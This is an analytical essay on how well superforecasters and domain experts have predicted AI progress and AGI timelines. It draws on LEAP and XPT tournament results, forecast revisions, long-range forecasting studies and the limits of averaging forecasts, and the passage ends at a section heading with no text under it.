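In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, measured on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their broad impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

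According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Panelists gave a probability for each level, so each person's forecast has an average level. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 raises that average by 0.2.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
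| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level (38%). By spring 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century" (43%). The share of experts who considered that level most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

Few participants changed their views dramatically, and about 74% stayed within one level of their earlier average. Another 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. If those figures describe the 264, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 made a large move down, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a real shift comes more from the averages and from the change in what people thought most likely. The superforecasters may have moved towards the experts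 partly because FRI had published the experts' first answers.

None of this can be converted into a change of AGI date, because the scale measures AI's effects on society, not its abilities. Electricity reached level 8 although it has no intelligence, and a panelist could raise their forecast because companies were adopting existing models faster than expected. The question also stops at 2040, so someone who moved AGI from 2070 to 2050 might leave their answer unchanged. The superforecasters' 2047 date for AGI remains a single estimate, made six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

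### How to read a revision

A group's forecast date can change because people changed their minds, because different people answered or because the question changed. LEAP's comparison counts only people who answered both times and keeps the wording fixed, which rules out the last two causes. Lifland's record rules out a change of people but not a change of question. Forecasts must also use the same statistic and the same assumptions to be comparable. The November 2026 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they should be earlier than forecasts that allow for a pause.

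Even a real revision may not reflect news about AI. Lifland's July 2022 change followed missed predictions, while much of his late 2025 change came from a new forecasting model. Both are legitimate reasons to revise, but a reader who had already allowed for the old model's flaw should have ignored the part of the change that came from the new one. Similarly, Epoch AI argues that when forecasters overestimated 2025 benchmark progress, how far they should move their AGI dates depends on how much those dates relied on benchmarks. Lifland's date relies on them heavily, but the founders of Mechanize consider benchmarks a poor guide to AGI, so a surprising score gives them less reason to revise theirs.

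Repeated revisions in one direction look like a sign of slow learning, because a forecaster who can predict their next change should make it now. In symbols, if some piece of news has probability *q*, and the forecaster would then hold probability *p*₁ with the news and *p*₂ without it, today's probability should be

*p* = *qp*₁ + (1 − *q*)*p*₂

Even when the expected change in a forecast is zero, the most likely change may not be. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough next year that would raise this to 60%. Without the breakthrough, the forecast should fall to about 15.6%, since 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15.6% ≈ 20%. The forecaster therefore has a 90% chance of revising slightly downwards, and may do so several years in a row without making a mistake.

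The rule also applies only to probabilities, because median years move later automatically as time passes without AGI. With a constant 5% chance each year, the median is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves one year later every year. Under Laplace's rule, it moves two years later every year. Some of the drift in 2025 was therefore automatic, but Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years in nine months, which is more than passing time alone can explain. Passing time can't move a median earlier, so the 2026 revisions to earlier dates must have come from evidence, new modelling or other people's opinions.

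Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2022 and April 2025, which at most suggests that he kept underrating AI. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. Forecasters who always underrated AI would also have kept moving their dates earlier in 2025, but most of those who revised that year moved them later. Lifland went from 2031 to 2035 that year and reversed course within months, which looks more like an overreaction to a slow period and a new model than a failure to react.

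The best evidence of under-reaction comes from a forecaster's own account. In April 2026, the forecaster who writes FutureSearch's tracker said that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, but admitted to having a fair idea of where the next one would go.

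## How well have superforecasters predicted AI progress so far?

Superforecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. In the XPT in 2022, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that had all happened by July 2025, while domain experts gave them 24.6%. On LEAP, the two groups have made similar forecasts of AI's abilities, and both expected advances in mathematics to come years later than they did. Superforecasters also expected AI to have little effect on jobs and economic growth by now, and that has held up, but nearly everyone expected the same.

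### Four AI results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, compares the forecasts with what happened.

Three of the AI questions were about the best score a language model would reach on a benchmark. The benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, whose results had already led Lifland to revise his dates in July 2022, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for exceptional school students. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and the last column is the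 experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts did better on all four, although they didn't give any of them even a 50% chance.

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran contests to predict benchmark scores, including those on MATH. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters from the prediction platform Hypermind made the largest errors and that their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the same contests but concludes nearly the opposite, that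 experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. Both accounts agree that predictions were too low, so the contests are better evidence that both groups underestimated progress than of which group did so more. Hypermind also recruits its own forecasters, who may not meet Good Judgment's standard for the title "superforecaster".

### How much should four surprises count?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the XPT results favour the experts. It is the probability of the results according to one group's forecasts, divided by their probability according to the other's. If the four questions were independent, the ratios in the table would multiply:

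2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

On that assumption, the superforecasters had given the whole set of results a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500. The results were therefore about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. Someone who started with even odds on which group was the better guide to AI would multiply those odds by this likelihood ratio, reaching 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, or more than 98% confidence.

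That is much too confident, because all four results reflect one surge in AI. Better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks, and many of the same improvements in training helped with Olympiad problems. Suppose that a single fact, whether AI was about to improve quickly, decided everything. Then the experts beat the superforecasters on one question, not four, and a reasonable figure for its weight is the geometric mean of the ratios:

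65^(1/4) ≈ 2.8

With odds of 2.8 to 1, the person who started undecided is only 74% sure. The right figure is probably higher, because a model could have become good at competition maths without improving much at reading. If the four results are worth two independent ones, the ratio is about 8 and the confidence 89%. Someone who started out favouring superforecasters by 3 to 1 would be roughly undecided with a ratio of 2.8 and favour the experts with a ratio of 8.

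Murphy and colleagues give another reason for caution. They describe the AI experts as a small sample, compared with around 80 superforecasters, so a few unusually optimistic experts could have produced much of the difference.

### Near-equal accuracy across all 38 questions

The other settled questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and other indicators of AI progress. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

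Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

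XPT teams had argued that specialists tend to be too optimistic about their own field. The climate results fit that argument, but the AI results don't. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have beaten the superforecasters on AI and lost to them on climate, so part of the AI experts' advantage may have come from an optimism that happened to be right about AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts did about one standard deviation better than a typical individual, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. The algorithms did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

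"No change" would have been a terrible forecast of AI benchmark scores, though. The near-tie across 38 questions is weak evidence about skill at predicting AI, because the average includes so many questions on which cautious forecasts did well. Accuracy on the 38 questions was also not associated with any particular view of long-term risk.

### What LEAP's panel expected in 2025 and 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many of LEAP's forecasts with results up to October. Benjamin Todd has been a LEAP panelist since August 2025, so he was also assessing his own forecasts. The table combines his figures with the institute's. The institute doesn't always publish a separate median for superforecasters, and sometimes reports only that their answers were similar to the experts'.

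| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Similar to experts | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | Similar to experts | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Similar to experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | Average below 23% | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
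| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | Similar to experts | 10% | Navier–Stokes apparently solved in September 2026, Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of original math problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. The panel modestly underestimated AI's score for 2025. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, and the actual score was just below that. The panel's forecasts for later years were much less accurate. The median expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% at the end of 2030, but AI passed that level more than four years before then.

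Todd blames some of his own errors on misreading how scores rise. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a jump from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Odds make this easier to see. The panel's starting score of 19%, from April 2025, is odds of 0.23, and the 40.7% reached eight and a half months later is odds of 0.69, nearly three times as high. Another near-tripling over the same length of time would have given about 67% by mid-September 2026, already above what the panel expected for the end of 2027, so reading the curve correctly would have helped a lot. But the actual score was 94%, or odds of nearly 16, so progress also sped up in 2026.

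People who followed AI closely did better on the 2025 score. The 421 volunteers whose forecasts Epoch AI analysed had a median of 40%, even though they forecast months before LEAP's panel did. They may have had a better starting point, because OpenAI had reported 24% for its o3 model, while LEAP showed its panelists a best score of 19% from Epoch's own tests. The volunteers also came close on three of the other four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on real software problems, where they were 7 points too high. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

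The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts look worse than they were. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* first reported them, the top score had just jumped to 33%, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. A reader pointed out in the comments that the hard set had only 15 problems. The best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and the new model, GPT-5.2, solved five. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems. The panel's forecasts were clearly too low, but a few lucky solutions could account for a good part of the gap. One group of superforecasters also anticipated the trend much better, with a quarter of them expecting at least 60% by 2030.

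The superforecasters' median forecast for the time horizon at the end of December 2026 was 3.5 hours, which was slightly higher than the other groups' but will probably turn out far too low. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives a starting point of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, so the forecast implies one doubling every seven months. Kokotajlo had just cut his estimate of the doubling time to four months, which would give 6.4 hours by the end of December. Todd forecast six hours, and in October he considered that on track.

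The superforecasters' forecast of company revenue was too low by at least a tenth with five months to go. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. (Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.) A year earlier, Epoch's volunteers had missed by more, forecasting $16 billion for three companies that reached $30.4 billion. Todd may have overcorrected, since his own median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

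### Predicting a Millennium Prize Problem

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and six were still unsolved. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

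Todd reports that in September 2026 an AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, though formal validation could take several years. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

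An event to which people gave 10% is not, by itself, proof of bad forecasting. What makes this one more telling is how closely the figures match the record of mathematicians without AI. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, so the chance of at least one more in *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/25)

Starting from September 2025, the historical rate gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures almost exactly match the panel's forecasts. Some panelists cited the historical rate, but others reached low figures by different reasoning, and the match may be a coincidence. Either way, the panel's short-run forecasts imply that AI would barely speed up the solution of such problems.

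Some panelists gave low answers because of the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and several panelists thought this made the early deadlines nearly impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. They could have been quite optimistic about AI's ability and still answered 5%. Others doubted AI's ability, arguing that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques while Millennium problems need new concepts, and that AI would need a different architecture to produce such concepts.

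A quarter of the experts gave 3% or less for 2027, and another quarter gave 20% or more. Todd gave 7%. He reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. LEAP's answers imply a date in the late 2030s, so the superforecasters were much closer on this question than the researchers, though the researchers' question may have required AI to do more by itself.

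### Did superforecasters do worst?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to eighteen months to come true would have done well.

His ranking of superforecasters below experts fits the XPT results much better than LEAP's. On FrontierMath and the Millennium problems, LEAP's superforecasters gave about the same answers as the experts, and on the time horizon they were slightly closer. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts in LEAP's first three surveys and found no clear difference on 69% of them. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Their lower forecasts were often about the use and effects of AI, such as self-driving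 taxis, electricity demand and overall impact on society.

The credit Todd gives company leaders also depends on lenient scoring. Leaders rarely attach probabilities to their predictions or say what would count as a miss. Anthropic's chief executive predicted that AI would do 90% of coding within six months. One LEAP panelist called this prediction "a fantastic dud", but it could pass Todd's test if it came true a year late.

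Checking forecasts before their deadlines also tends to turn up underestimates. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast that is too low is proven wrong as soon as a model beats it, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. For example, Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion couldn't be marked wrong in October. If half the panel's forecasts for 2027 were too low and half too high, a review in 2026 would find only the low ones. This bias can't explain a gap as large as 94% against 55%, but it means the count of misses in late 2026 exaggerates how one-sided the errors will be once the deadlines pass. Epoch's analysis has less of this problem because Epoch waited until the end of 2025, and it found a more mixed record.

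### Jobs, growth and other effects

Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. LEAP's superforecasters, experts and public respondents generally expected no significant loss of blue-collar or service jobs by 2027 or 2030. The median expert expected 2% more white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than in January 2025, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. Todd writes that, as he and most other forecasters had expected, AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026.

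This success does little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose superforecasters had given a 97% chance of no large effect by late 2026, and people who expected AGI by 2030 had given 93%. The likelihood ratio would be 1.04, so the result would hardly favour the superforecasters. Todd, who had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also expected a normal economy. The employment forecasts also have deadlines of 2027 and 2030, and a quarter of the experts expected white-collar jobs to fall by more than 4% by 2030.

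Forecasters can underestimate AI companies' revenue and still be right about AI's effect on GDP. Revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year is enormous for two young companies but only about a thousandth of the world economy. Even if it doubled every year, it would take several years to show clearly in GDP figures.

The panelists' forecast of AI use at work is hard to judge because the starting figure was later revised. Most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of US work hours by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the result at 5.7%. LEAP had shown them a figure of 2% for 2024, so they were expecting use to double, but the researchers who produced that figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, use grew by only about 40%, and the panelists underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth.

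Self-driving cars will provide a clearer test of superforecasters' caution about adoption. In 2025 they expected driverless vehicles to provide 2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 8% in 2030, while experts expected 7% and 20%. The share in late 2024 was about 0.27%. One panelist extrapolated the growth of Waymo's fleet and got 1.4% for the start of 2028 and 18% for the start of 2031. If that growth continues, the superforecasters could be more accurate for 2027 and the experts for 2030.

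### Which errors matter for AGI dates?

Because LEAP and the XPT define "AGI" and "advanced AI" mainly by what AI can do, underestimates of AI's abilities are evidence that their dates are too late. Good Judgment's panel and Samotsvety's first survey forecast an economic transformation, so their dates also depend on how quickly AI affects jobs and growth. These effects have so far been about as small as forecasters with early and late dates both expected, which gives no reason to move the dates earlier or later.

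In Epoch's analysis, volunteers who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later, so a missed benchmark forecast alone need not change a forecaster's AGI date much. A miss matters more when it undermines the reason for a late date. Several XPT teams thought AGI would need new breakthroughs, and LEAP panelists who gave low odds on the Millennium problems often thought that language models could not produce original ideas. Todd had also expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new discoveries. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against that argument in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about jobs where computers can't check the answers, and LEAP's definition includes all such jobs that are mainly non-physical.

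There are some signs that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress outside mathematics and programming. Epoch cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models could help people do biological work. Superforecasters also appear to have underestimated AI's progress in forecasting. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030 and the public in 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably already matched superforecasters.

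Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that Metaculus's professional forecasters, who answer the same new questions as the AI models, have won all of its quarterly contests. If the institute is right, AI matched superforecasters' skill sooner than they expected, though their forecasts were the closest of the three groups'.

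Revenue affects AGI dates indirectly. One XPT team expected growth in training spending to slow because it would soon exceed the budgets of the largest companies. AI companies that earn more than forecasters expected can pay for more computing power themselves and borrow more easily, so they should reach that limit later than the team thought.

The superforecasters on LEAP gave their 2047 date in April and May 2026, when they could already see that AI had beaten their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 and their LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for the end of 2026. Moving the date earlier because of those results risks counting them twice. The 94% score on FrontierMath and the Riemann proof came later, and the panel has not published an AGI date since.

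## Does a record in geopolitics justify deferring to superforecasters on AGI?

A good record in geopolitics is a reason to give superforecasters' AGI dates some weight, but not to adopt them outright. Their accuracy has been measured mostly on forecasts a few months ahead. In the best study of 25-year forecasts, specialists beat generalists on one of two topics, and neither group had an edge on the second. But AI researchers and company leaders have no proven record on AGI dates either, so readers still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

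### The case for deferring

Deferring to a forecaster means adopting their probability in place of your own, or at least moving most of the way towards it. The case for deferring starts with calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics, most of which they had never studied professionally. That suggests they have a general skill, which may apply to AI as it did to other unfamiliar topics.

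Averaging many forecasts removes much of the error in individual forecasts, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Most superforecasters also have little to gain from predicting an early or late date for AGI, whereas AI companies use early dates to raise money.

*Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, published by the think tank IFP (2023), adds that anyone can look up a forecaster's score, but it is hard to tell a good expert from a merely prominent one. Even if the best AI expert would beat the best forecaster, a policymaker who can't identify that expert may be choosing between a top forecaster and an average expert. No group has a record of predicting AGI dates, so a record on other questions looks better than none.

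The argument that superforecasters have little stake in the answer holds up fairly well. When asked when AI would beat them at forecasting, they gave an earlier date than experts did, whereas people protecting their trade would be expected to give a later one. But people with little stake in the answer can also have little reason to work hard on it. The other parts of the case need more testing.

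### Forecasts that took 25 years to settle

Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were for one to six months ahead, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019). Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He searched for old forecasting exercises that he could check, but learned very little from them.

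Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One, from 1964, was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", with no definition of such a machine. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Most exercises also lacked a simple baseline, such as extending the current trend, to show how hard the questions were. In many cases nobody seems to have planned to check the answers, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

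Today's AGI forecasts come with probabilities and written definitions, which fixes the first two problems. Incentives are still weak, since a panelist who gives a careless answer about 2050 will probably never face consequences for it.

Muehlhauser quotes Tetlock's earlier view that there was no evidence of anyone predicting geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Tetlock later found some evidence in forecasts he had collected himself. In 1988 and 1997, he had asked specialists and highly educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last questions came due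 in 2022, and examined the same data again in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible changes that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' sorting score, 5 years and 25 years | 0.98 and 0.97 | About 0.86 and 0.75 |
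| Generalists' sorting score, 5 years and 25 years | 0.93 and 0.89 | About 0.86 and 0.75 |

The sorting score, usually called the area under the curve, is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

People can forecast some things 25 years ahead. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead over generalists grew as forecasts looked further ahead, because the specialists' accuracy barely fell while the generalists' accuracy fell more. Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average chances of 71% to 75% of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, compared with 51% to 54% from generalists. On borders, accuracy fell much faster and specialist knowledge made no significant difference.

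This small study had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and concede that they posed easy questions in a calm period.

The study also doesn't test superforecasters, since Tetlock hadn't selected the generalists for accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues cite research in which selecting superforecasters improved accuracy by 25% to 40%, but that research covered short-range questions. Nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain in 25-year forecasts.

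### Is AGI more like a bomb or a border?

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose commentary Tetlock and colleagues discuss, thinks expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. Building a nuclear weapon takes well-understood steps, so a specialist can track a country's progress, but borders change for too many reasons for specialists to learn a regular pattern.

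AGI resembles both kinds of question in the study. Computing power and the length of tasks that AI can complete have grown fairly steadily, and people who study those trends should understand them better than outsiders do. If those trends are enough to produce AGI, the study's results would favour AI specialists. If AGI still needs a new idea, its date may be as hard to predict as a secession, and the results would favour nobody. They don't favour generalists in either case, since the generalists' tiny lead on borders could easily be chance.

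The comparison is imperfect because nuclear specialists could learn from several countries that had already built the bomb, while AI specialists have no earlier AGI to study. Today's superforecasters are also probably better forecasters than the generalists of 1997.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives another reason to value technical understanding. Sports results depend partly on luck, which no amount of knowledge can remove. The date of AGI may depend much less on luck, because someone who understood AI well enough would have a good sense of whether AGI was close. If so, much of today's uncertainty comes from ignorance about the technology, and being careful with probabilities is of limited help. A war or a ban on large training runs could still change the date, however, and superforecasters are used to forecasting such events.

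The study also found that most people whose first forecast was 10% or more raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25. These forecasters may have expected the risk to fall, or they may have stayed too close to their first number. The second mistake would make AGI dates too late.

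Long-range records are also fragile when they depend on a single event. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years, and the other participants gave 18%. The specialists scored better because no weapon was used, but one nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking. People who expect AGI late are in the same position, since their record improves each year without AGI but could worsen sharply when it arrives.

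### What a null result can show

If skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting, the most accurate short-term forecasters should tend to agree about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by comparing XPT participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

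The test could easily have missed a modest relationship. With 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.15, and wider if some people skipped questions. Luck also affects anyone's score on 38 questions, which makes a real correlation look smaller. If lasting skill accounted for 40% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as

0.2 × √0.4 ≈ 0.13

which is within the margin of error. The participants were also much alike in accuracy, which makes any pattern harder to see.

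A lack of correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates wouldn't prove that skill fails to carry over. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 3%, and good forecasters cluster around it while poor ones scatter evenly between much lower and much higher figures. Skill then matters a great deal, even though accuracy doesn't correlate with giving a high or low estimate. And the test was about risks, not AGI dates.

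The result does undermine one popular argument, because neither people who worry about AI nor people who don't can claim that the tournament's most accurate forecasters agreed with them. A better test will come in 2030, when more of the questions resolve, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The institute can then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the rest of the century.

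### Errors that averaging leaves in

Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging forecasts helped most on the 25-year questions, where a simple mean did slightly better than a more sophisticated method. They suggest that forecasts that far ahead differ mainly because of random error, which averaging cancels out.

It can't cancel an error that everyone shares. Suppose each forecaster's AGI date has a typical error of 20 years, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they rely on similar history and similar rules of thumb. The typical error of the mean of *n* forecasts is

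20 × √(0.5 + 0.5/*n*)

If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 20 years and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of their average forecast has a standard deviation of 14.4 years with 30 forecasters and 14.1 years with 3,000. If the errors were independent, it would be 3.7 years with only 30 forecasters.

Superforecasters gave low odds to all four of the XPT's settled AI results, which looks like a shared error of this kind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Averaging the forecasts within each group would not have removed the disagreement between the two groups.

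### Do top forecasters beat experts?

Superforecasting owes much of its fame to a claim that talented amateurs beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. The consultancy Arb Research reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022). The reviewers were almost certain that good forecasters beat the public and simple models, but found surprisingly few studies that compared good forecasters with experts.

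The claim that the forecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts rests on an uneven comparison. On 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market for intelligence analysts. That method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, while the analysts' market did neither. IFP estimates that the forecasters' advantage was about 10% when they also used a prediction market, which was not statistically significant.

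Most of the forecasters in that comparison weren't superforecasters, as a reader pointed out and the reviewers accepted. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, confirm on behalf of Good Judgment that no direct comparison exists. The nearest substitute is from the following year, when a superforecaster-only market did about as well as the project's best method. It is also unclear whether the analysts count as experts, since a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

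The closest thing to a fair comparison of forecasters and experts covered infectious diseases. Across 217 questions, experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. Those experts had chosen to take part, so they may have been better forecasters than most of their colleagues.

The modest finding is more believable because one of the reviewers, Misha Yagudin, is a founder of Samotsvety and had good reason to hope for a large forecaster advantage. The reviewers also suggest, with only 40% confidence, that expertise may help more in complex fields such as machine learning, and that it might be worth seeking out AI professionals who are interested in forecasting. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected in the comments that most of the cited research didn't involve superforecasters. He also argued that combining superforecasters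 with experts produces the best results, which fits the disease study.

### Lifland's ranking

Eli Lifland published Samotsvety's forecasts in September 2022 and ranked sources by how much weight he would give them. He was ranking sources of forecasts about existential risk from AI, not AGI dates, but most of his reasons apply to both.

1. Individuals with great judgment who have spent a very long time on the question, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith
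2. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts
3. The pooled forecasts of other superforecasters
4. AI experts with great judgment who haven't spent long on the question
5. Everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers

He was least sure where to rank the fourth group, which he thought could belong anywhere from second to fourth. He gave Metaculus little weight because it lets anyone take part and rewards quick answers to many questions, and he guessed that fewer than 20% of those forecasting AI there had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. He thought most of the researchers didn't see forecasting powerful AI as part of their job and had incoherent views about it.

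Lifland's assessment may be biased because he was judging his own team, Samotsvety, though he didn't put it first. He admitted this but said he was fairly confident from personal experience, which readers can't check.

His standard also supports ranking other superforecasters higher than he did. He valued time spent on the subject, and the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Good Judgment probably studied it more closely than some of Samotsvety's members did. By that standard, the reviewers had a good claim to second place, and they were far less worried about AI than Samotsvety was.

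The top of the ranking is the hardest part to use because few people have a scored record on AI over decades. Readers have to judge who has "great judgment" in some other way, and will probably choose people whose conclusions already seem sensible to them. Pooling forecasts from a group chosen in advance at least makes it harder to select people for their conclusions.

### Todd's case for discounting superforecasters

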